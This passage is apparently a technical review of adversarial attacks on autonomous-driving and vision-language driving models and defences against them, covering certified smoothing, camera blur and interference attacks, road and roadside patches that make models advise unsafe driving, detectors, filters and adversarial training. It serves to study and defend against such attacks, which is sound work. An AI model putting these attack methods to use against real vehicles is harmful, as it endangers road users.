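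A guaranteed reward also doesn't rule out crashes. The simulator rewards speed and keeping to the right-hand lane as well as avoiding collisions, so a fast car that crashes near the end could outscore a slow one that arrives safely. Giving a reward of 1 for a drive without a crash and 0 otherwise would solve this.

### An attacker who saves the budget

A fixed budget per frame suits an attacker who disturbs every frame equally. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the attacker one ℓ2 budget $B$ for the whole episode. The attacker can watch what happens and save the budget for the frames that matter most. This makes the proof harder, because later perturbations depend on the noise the policy drew earlier, so the attack no longer just shifts the noise distribution. They prove that such an attacker still gains nothing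 over one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability $p$ without an attack, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

A policy that avoids crashing on 99% of drives would still do so on at least 91% when $B=\sigma$ and at least 63% when $B=2\sigma$. The theorem also extends the percentile bound of Wu and colleagues to attackers who adapt, because an attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ per step has a total budget of at most $\epsilon\sqrt H$.

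Policy smoothing also needs little computation at run time. The policy adds noise to each observation once and acts on the result, and the developer estimates $p$ beforehand from simulated episodes. By comparison, the method of Wu and colleagues took two to nine seconds to certify the action at each step on their hardware.

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks, none of which involves driving on a road. In one round of the video game Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed score was higher than the score an undefended policy achieved under attack. In a full game of Pong, where the winner needs 21 goals, the guarantee became useless because the bound allows for the possibility that one early perturbation ruins all later play, although each round of Pong starts almost afresh.

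A long drive resembles the full game. Suppose a car passes 100 similar junctions, crashes at one in 10,000 when nobody attacks it, and faces an attacker with a budget of $0.3\sigma$ at each. The total budget is $3\sigma$, and the whole-drive formula guarantees only a 25% chance of arriving without a crash. Certifying each junction separately guarantees a 99.97% chance of passing each one safely and a 97% chance of passing all 100. The 97% figure is valid only if each junction's guarantee holds however the car arrives there, even if an earlier attack left it going too fast.

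*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) reports tighter bounds on the total reward, especially for larger budgets in the Atari game Freeway. The advantage shrank at higher noise. The paper also covers attacks that change the policy's actions. Kumar and colleagues' formula is the best possible when the reward distribution is known exactly, so the improvement in the ℓ2 case presumably comes from better estimates with a limited number of episodes.

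### Left or right of the obstacle

All these methods are harder to apply when a policy has several good answers. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the mean of the steering angles can point it straight at the obstacle. The median avoids this for a single steering angle, but a whole path has many coordinates, and taking the median of each separately can still produce a path that the policy never proposed.

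In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) run the model on many noisy copies of the input and group similar outputs into clusters. They then drop the outliers in each cluster and average its remaining outputs. The method picks one cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size. It guarantees a minimum probability that the result lies in one of several boxes, one around each cluster, for every perturbation up to a chosen ℓ2 radius.

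Suppose 60% of the noisy outputs go left and 40% go right. An attack whose norm is a quarter of the noise level can shift the left share to anywhere between 50% and 69%. The attack can therefore influence which side the car chooses, but with high probability the chosen path still belongs to one of the two groups.

The method reduced crashes in simulated flights where a drone had to get past obstacles in wind to reach its goal. With 30 noisy copies per decision, the drone crashed on 10 of 100 flights, compared with 36 for the original controller and 41 for α-smoothing, which doesn't separate the clusters. The 90% reduction in collisions given in the abstract must refer to other runs, since a fall from 41 to 10 is a 76% reduction.

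The guarantee covers only one decision, not the whole flight. If a car made a new choice ten times a second while both clusters stayed equally large, it would steer left half the time and right the other half, and so head for the obstacle. Normally a small move to the left should make the left cluster dominate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The theorem also requires the clusters to be the same for the clean and attacked inputs, but a car under attack would have to build them from the attacked input.

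### The assumptions side by side

| Guarantee | Attacker's budget | Model of the car or road | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified control | ℓ2 radius on every image; other sensors untouched | Linear equations for small tyre slip; stiffness within the range | Unlimited if every range is right |
| Single action | ℓ2 radius on one observation | None | One decision |
| Percentile of total reward | Same ℓ2 limit on every observation | A simulator that matches the road | Fixed; weakens with its square root |
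| Search for lowest reward | Same ℓ2 limit on every observation | A simulator without randomness | Ten steps on Highway |
| Policy smoothing | One ℓ2 total for the drive, no separate limit per frame | A simulator that matches the road | Fixed number of steps |
| Clustered smoothing | ℓ2 radius on one input | None | One decision |

### Forecasting other vehicles

Researchers have also applied smoothing to trajectory predictors, which forecast where other vehicles will go so that a planner can decide how to drive. Figueiredo and colleagues used recordings from a driving simulator in which people decided whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. They added a rule that the oncoming car goes ahead if the forecast gives at least a 95% chance that the other driver will wait. Both vehicles would have gone in 2.5% of 200 cases with clustered smoothing, 7.5% with the plain mean and 16.5% with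 α-smoothing. Averaging had made the forecasts from the last two methods overconfident about what the other driver would do. A car that never went would score 0%, so the rates need to be read together with the number of safe gaps the car would have passed up under each method.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* tested smoothing against a hostile driver who alters their driving slightly to mislead the forecast. The attack shifts the vehicle's recorded path by up to 1 m while keeping it physically possible. The defence averages 20 forecasts made from noisy versions of that path. One version of the defence adds the noise to the positions, and another adds it to the acceleration and steering that produced them.

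The table gives the average forecast error in metres for two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, before and after smoothing. The smoothing uses the lowest noise level, applied to positions for Trajectron++ and to controls for ADAPT, without retraining either model.

| Model and data | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulator | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
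| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 → 0.34 | 4.99 → 1.41 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| ADAPT, simulator | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.87 → 1.51 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in every row, but by very little for Trajectron++ in the simulator. On real roundabouts, it cut that model's error under attack by more than half but nearly tripled its error without an attack. The choice of noise matters a great deal. Smoothing with strong noise on the controls doubled Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts under the smallest attack, to 10.6 m. Training the model on noisy controls worked much better, with an error of 1.10 m under the largest attack and 0.38 m without an attack.

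The paper computes no certificates, so its results depend on how strong the attack is. With smoothing, ADAPT's error in the simulator fell from 1.51 to 1.43 m as the attacker's limit rose from 0.25 to 1 m. As with IGCARL, this suggests that the attack was weak. A hostile driver who planned around the smoothing could probably mislead the forecast more.

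## Physical attacks and defences for vision-language driving models

An attacker can mislead a car without touching its software by driving maliciously near it, disturbing its camera, or placing a printed pattern in the camera's view. Most of the defences covered so far were designed for other kinds of attack. Module-wise adversarial training assumes noise inside the planner, and an ℓ2 certificate covers changes far smaller than a patch. Researchers have tried detecting physical attacks, filtering the image before the policy uses it, and retraining the policy on images with patches. Detectors work very well on attacks that were in their training data, while simple filters have mostly failed. Retraining has the best evidence, including tests against an attacker who adapts to it, but that evidence comes from experiments on robot arms.

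### Blur, interference and ghost objects

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, attacked the cameras of two driving agents in CARLA. Both agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, also use lidar, which the attacks left alone. The attacker had no access to either agent. Sahu and colleagues simulated three attacks by altering the camera images:

- Sound waves disturb the motion sensor that stabilizes the camera, which blurs the image.
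- Electromagnetic interference in the camera's circuits produces coloured strips.
- A digital attack adds faint patterns, within an ℓ∞ budget ε, that object detectors mistake for objects.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another car or 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table gives their scores under attacks on every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, at 20 frames a second.

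| Attack | Transfuser: every frame / 4th / 11th | Interfuser: every frame / 4th / 11th |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 / 18.0 / 36.0 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 / 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60.0 | 50.0 / 35.0 / 42.0 |
| Weak interference | 13.0 / 13.0 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 100 / 60.0 |
| Medium interference | 69.9 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42.0 / 70.0 |
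| Strong interference | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60.0 / 12.6 / 100 |

Blur on every frame did the most damage, causing Transfuser to collide 11 times, run three red lights and get stuck after 65% of the route. A model can score near zero without crashing. Under strong interference on every frame, Transfuser stopped permanently after about 3 m.

The scores are too noisy to rank the other attacks. Each one appears to come from a single drive along the same 1,130 m route, and one collision with a car lowers the score by 40%. Medium interference did not hurt Transfuser's score when applied to every fourth frame, but cut it to 21.6 when applied to every eleventh. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its attacked drives, higher than in its clean drive, because it ran out of time in the clean one.

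Transfuser averaged a score of 35 and Interfuser 57 over all 18 attacked drives. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's higher score to its safety controller, which limits the commands that reach the car. The controller also made Interfuser drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, so it completed only 74% of the clean route. The two agents differ in other ways too, but the controller appears to protect against attacks while greatly reducing performance when there is no attack.

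### A detector with a perfect score

The AD2 detector works outside the driving agent. It takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views, and a small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One attention module then compares the three cameras, and a second compares the two moments in time. The detector then labels the input as clean, blur, ghost objects or interference.

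Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on one CARLA route and tested it on another. The table shows the percentage of frames in each class that each method labelled correctly.

| Method | Clean | Blur | Ghost objects | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of image sharpness | 89.8% | 100% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Kernel PCA | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CyberDet | 97.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
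| AD2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CyberDet's 97.5% accuracy on clean frames means a false alarm every two seconds at 20 frames a second. AD2 raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean frames. If the frames were independent, this would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, or one every 30 seconds, but they all come from one route, so the uncertainty is larger. AD2 is also fast enough, taking 0.16 milliseconds per check on a graphics card.

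The perfect score applies to three attacks that the detector had seen in training. Kernel PCA flags images that differ from normal ones and isn't trained on attacks. It separated blurred frames from the rest but couldn't distinguish frames with ghost objects or interference from clean ones. This suggests that AD2 succeeds by recognizing each attack's traces, and it may miss an attack that leaves different ones.

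Nobody has tested AD2 against an adaptive attack. Sahu and colleagues argue that such an attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would disrupt. Their argument is plausible for blur and interference, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally. They also cite Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which describes attacks that got past ten detectors.

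### After the alarm

Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could stop safely or switch to a backup controller with precomputed actions, such as parking. They leave this to future work and never ran the detector with a driving agent, so there is no driving score for the defended system.

How the car responds to an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. If every alarm stops the car, an attacker who can blur the camera can stop it at will, perhaps on a motorway. Stopping is better than 11 collisions, but the attack still succeeds. A false alarm every 30 seconds would also make such a car useless. The car could instead briefly ignore its cameras and rely on lidar, which these attacks don't affect, but lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

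AD2 looks for inconsistencies between images, but a pattern printed on the road may not create any, because every camera and every frame shows it correctly.

### Filtering the picture of a dirty road

Filters are meant to remove an attack without having to recognize it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried five filters on the lane-centring system in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The system isn't end-to-end, because one network detects the lane lines and a separate controller steers towards the middle of the lane. The attack uses a patch on the road surface that looks like ordinary dirt and shifts the lane that the network detects.

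Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. Without a defence, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded across 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, taking 0.9 seconds or less on average.

The filters were JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, added random noise, median blur, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses the image and rebuilds it). Sato and colleagues varied each filter's strength and measured how often the car kept its lane without a patch. At settings where it always did, 99% to 100% of attacks succeeded. Stronger filtering stopped more attacks but also made the car leave its lane on roads without a patch.

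Sato and colleagues suggest that the filters fail because they were designed for faint digital noise, whereas a patch is plainly visible. Lane markings, like the patch, are patterns of contrast on the road, so a filter gentle enough to preserve a worn marking will probably preserve the patch too. The filters failed even though the attack was apparently not designed to get past them, and an adaptive attack could only do better. Deng and colleagues had more success with two of the same filters, but used them to detect digital noise rather than remove it.

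The car's other safety features didn't prevent a collision either. Sato and colleagues recorded the effect of an attack in simulation and replayed it in a real Toyota Camry driving towards cardboard boxes. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detector as the steering. The forward-collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic braking never engaged.

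A useful backup therefore needs information that the patch can't change. Sato and colleagues discuss lidar, which can pick up lane markings from their reflections, and detailed maps, but they tested neither. By their figures, a car in the middle of its lane crosses the line after drifting only 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road. A map check would have to detect smaller differences than these between the map and the detected lane, even though errors in the car's estimated position also produce differences.

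### NutVLM: mask the patch, change the question

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Versions for driving, such as Dolphins, can describe a scene, answer questions about it and recommend an action. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines detection and filtering to protect these models, and treats patches differently from noise that covers the whole image.

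The detector, NutNet++, rebuilds the image block by block and measures the error in each block. The defence then works as follows:

1. If the errors are small and scattered, it passes the image on unchanged.
2. If they cluster in one region, it assumes a patch and covers the region in grey.
3. If they are large and spread out, it assumes whole-image noise and checks whether the image still matches the user's instruction.
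4. If the match is poor, it adds words to the instruction that bring the two closer together.

The last two steps use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, which makes it possible to measure how well they match. The added words needn't make sense to a person, and one example includes the fragments "pleasedel" and "remncar". A weakness is that CLIP also processes the attacked image, so if the noise misleads CLIP too, the new words may reinforce the error instead of correcting it.

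NutNet++ lets faint noise over the whole image through by design. When the total error is below the threshold, it flags an image only if the errors cluster, and it then always treats the image as containing a patch.

The next table shows how well Dolphins answered questions about driving scenes as the attack grew stronger. Scores are out of 100. For whole-image noise, the score is the average of accuracy, similarity to reference answers and a grade from a language model. For patches on traffic signs, it is only the language model's grade.

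| Attack and defence | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, no defence | 45.03 | 45.52 | 43.58 | 43.56 | 40.86 |
| Noise, JPEG compression | 43.20 | 42.85 | 41.50 | 41.10 | 39.25 |
| Noise, median filter | 45.25 | 44.55 | 43.75 | 43.70 | 40.05 |
| Noise, NutVLM | 46.83 | 45.71 | 44.97 | 44.59 | 41.74 |
| Patches, no defence | 55.57 | 52.46 | 52.36 | 51.14 | 50.86 |
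| Patches, NutVLM | 56.07 | 58.82 | 56.86 | 56.14 | 53.64 |

NutVLM's defence against patches is partly effective, as the strongest patches lowered the undefended model's score by 4.7 points but NutVLM's by only 2.4. Masking is limited when a patch covers a sign, because the grey block hides the sign too. The benefit also shrank as the patches grew.

The evidence that NutVLM defends against noise is much weaker. Its largest gain, 1.8 points, is on clean images, which a perfect detector would leave alone, so the score wouldn't change. At level 4 the gain is 0.9 points, and NutVLM has lost more of its clean score than the undefended model has. The extra words may help Dolphins answer questions whether or not there is an attack.

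Changing the instruction may not be necessary. Peng and colleagues tested grey masks alone against noise and report an average score of 44.80, compared with 44.99 for the version that changes the instruction. But they give that version's level 1 score as 46.83 in one table and 45.71 in another, and the lower figure reduces its average to 44.77.

The 4.89% improvement reported in the abstract is the sum of the average gains against noise (1.06 points) and patches (3.83 points), which come from different tests on different scales. Both averages also include the clean images. Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret because three of six other attacks raised Dolphins' score above its clean score, one of them by 2.4 points.

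The simple filters did no better here than on the dirty road. At level 4, six established defences, including JPEG compression and the median filter, all left Dolphins with a lower score than no defence. Total variation minimization, which smooths the image, lowered the score by 6.7 points, and the other five lowered it by 0.1 to 1.6.

NutNet++ classified 71.9% of the driving images correctly. Its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was 73.9%. Peng and colleagues call their main attack adaptive, but it adapts to driving models and not to NutVLM. An attacker who knew the defence could try to spread a patch's reconstruction error more evenly, or keep it below the threshold. Attacks that produce natural-looking images might also get past this kind of detector. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues,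 2026) used an image generator to make such an attack. It succeeded on 87% of daytime scenes against SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, though each image took about 6.7 seconds to make.

### Patches beside the road

Question-answering scores don't show whether a car would brake. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by attacking Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in CARLA. They put patches on roadside advertising in two scenes, one with a pedestrian on a crossing and one with a concrete barrier beside a highway. They could query the models but had no access to the weights.

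| Model | Unsafe advice, no attack | Unsafe advice, patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no attack | Pedestrian mentioned, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

Unsafe advice is the share of frames across both scenes in which the model recommended the action the attacker wanted, such as accelerating towards the crossing. Fernandez and colleagues don't report collisions.

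LeapVAD's output sometimes mentioned the pedestrian but still contained unsafe advice. In the crossing scene, the output mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames and contained unsafe advice in 68.4%. These shares add up to 116.6%, so at least 16.6% of frames had both. A defence that only restores object detection would not correct the advice in those frames.

A car could also wait until the model's advice is consistent across several frames before it acts. Fernandez and colleagues consider this inadequate because the unsafe advice lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row, or three to four seconds at their sampling rate, so a vote over three to five frames would confirm it. They infer this from the attack data and didn't test any defence.

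These patches should suit NutVLM's mask better than patches on traffic signs do, because covering an advertisement hides nothing that the driver needs. Speed would be a problem, however. On Peng and colleagues' hardware, NutVLM's instruction rewriting slowed Dolphins only from 0.46 to 0.44 frames a second, but at that rate a car approaching the crossing at 30 km/h would travel 19 m between answers. The patches worked best from 10 to 25 m away, so the car might get only one answer in that range.

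### Retraining against printed patches

Peng and colleagues rule out adversarial training for large vision-language models because it takes too much computation and worsens performance on clean images. Work on robot arms gives some reason to doubt this. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a patch defence that retrains only the visual encoder, as Xu and colleagues did in the work described earlier. They also tested whether a defence learned on some tasks can protect a policy trained for others. To transfer the defence, they averaged the changes that adversarial training made to the encoder's weights on the original tasks, rescaled the average and added it to the new policy's encoder, which needed no adversarial training of its own.

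The table shows success rates on two sets of simulated tasks, with patches visible to both of the robot's cameras. The last column gives results from an adaptive test, in which the researchers optimized new patches against each defended policy.

| Tasks and defence | No patch | Patches made for the undefended policy | Patches made for this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, none | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
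| Goal, adversarial training | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, transferred defence | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, none | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long, adversarial training | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long, transferred defence | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

Without a patch, both defences lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. They still helped a great deal against new patches, but on the Long tasks the adversarially trained policy's success rate under the adaptive attack was roughly half its rate with the old patches. Testing with the old patches alone would therefore have overstated its robustness.

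A defence can lose even more of its effect when the attack changes, so robustness to one patch attack is weak evidence of robustness to another. On OpenVLA, adversarial training against one kind of patch raised task success under that attack from zero to 60.4%, but success under a second attack was only 2.8%. SARF, a training method from the paper that introduced the second attack, achieved 74.6% under the first and 73.0% under the second.

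On a real robot arm, the transferred defence raised average success under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, a large gain, though the arm still failed more than half the time. This evidence comes from manipulation rather than driving, and an arm on a bench operates in much less varied conditions than a car.

The four defences compare as follows on cost and on adaptive attacks:

| Defence | Tested by | Nominal cost | Known attack | Adaptive attack |
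|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sahu and colleagues | No false alarms on 1,780 frames | Caught every attacked frame | Not tested |
| Input filters | Sato and colleagues | None if mild; lane departures if strong | 99–100% of attacks succeed if mild | Not tested |
| Detection with masking or new instructions | Peng and colleagues | None measured on answers | Gains of 0.2–1.4 points on noise, 2.8–6.4 on patches | Not tested |
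| Adversarial training of robot policies | Zhang and colleagues | 0.6–0.8 points of task success | Success rises from 10–22% to 85–96% | 44–85% success |

### Planners that choose among candidate paths

Many recent planners start from a fixed set of candidate paths, score each one based on the camera images, and drive the one with the highest score. *DiffusionDrive* uses a small set and refines the paths before scoring them, while the GTRS planners choose from thousands. A small change in the scores can therefore cause a large change in the path. If a safe path scores 0.62 and a dangerous one 0.58, an attack that lowers the first score by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03 makes the car take the dangerous path.

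*Off the Rails* attacked four such planners on NAVSIM. In one test, a white-box attacker changed the front camera's pixels by up to 8 brightness levels, computing the noise separately for each frame. In another, the attacker prepared one patch in advance and placed it on other vehicles in the images. The table gives the share of scenes in which the chosen path led to an at-fault collision, before and after each attack. The collision rates before the attack differ between the two tests.

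| Planner | Candidates | Pixel noise | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Small set | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

The patch did much less damage than the noise, as with the universal patterns used against UniAD, but it still raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate tenfold. A random patch raised the rate only to 2.2%, so most of the increase came from optimizing the pattern. The paper also reports a "success rate" of 51% to 69% for the patch, but random patches scored 42% to 55%, so this measure is a poor indicator of safety.

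The pixel attack maximizes dangerous features of the path, such as moving forward regardless of traffic or drifting sideways. It caused collisions in 38.4% of DiffusionDrive's scenes, while ordinary PGD, which maximizes the planner's training loss, caused them in only 9.1% with the same budget. Standard adversarial training uses that same loss to generate its examples, so a planner could learn to resist those examples and remain vulnerable to an attack aimed at collisions. The two-module example had a similar problem, because raising the tracking loss improved the plan.

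GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already score each path for collision risk and for staying on the road. GTRS-Dense was the most resistant to pixel noise, but GTRS-Aug still crashed in 45% of scenes. Both calculate these safety scores from the same image features they use for everything else, so an attack on the images can corrupt the scores too.

*Off the Rails* tests common defences in its appendix, and in its conclusion recommends explicit safety filtering between the scorer and the car. Such a filter could reject any path that runs into a known obstacle, however high the path's score. To withstand an attack on the camera, it would need to locate obstacles with lidar or radar, and at least one of the candidate paths would have to be safe. The filter would also have to avoid the overly cautious driving that kept Interfuser from finishing its route even without an attack.
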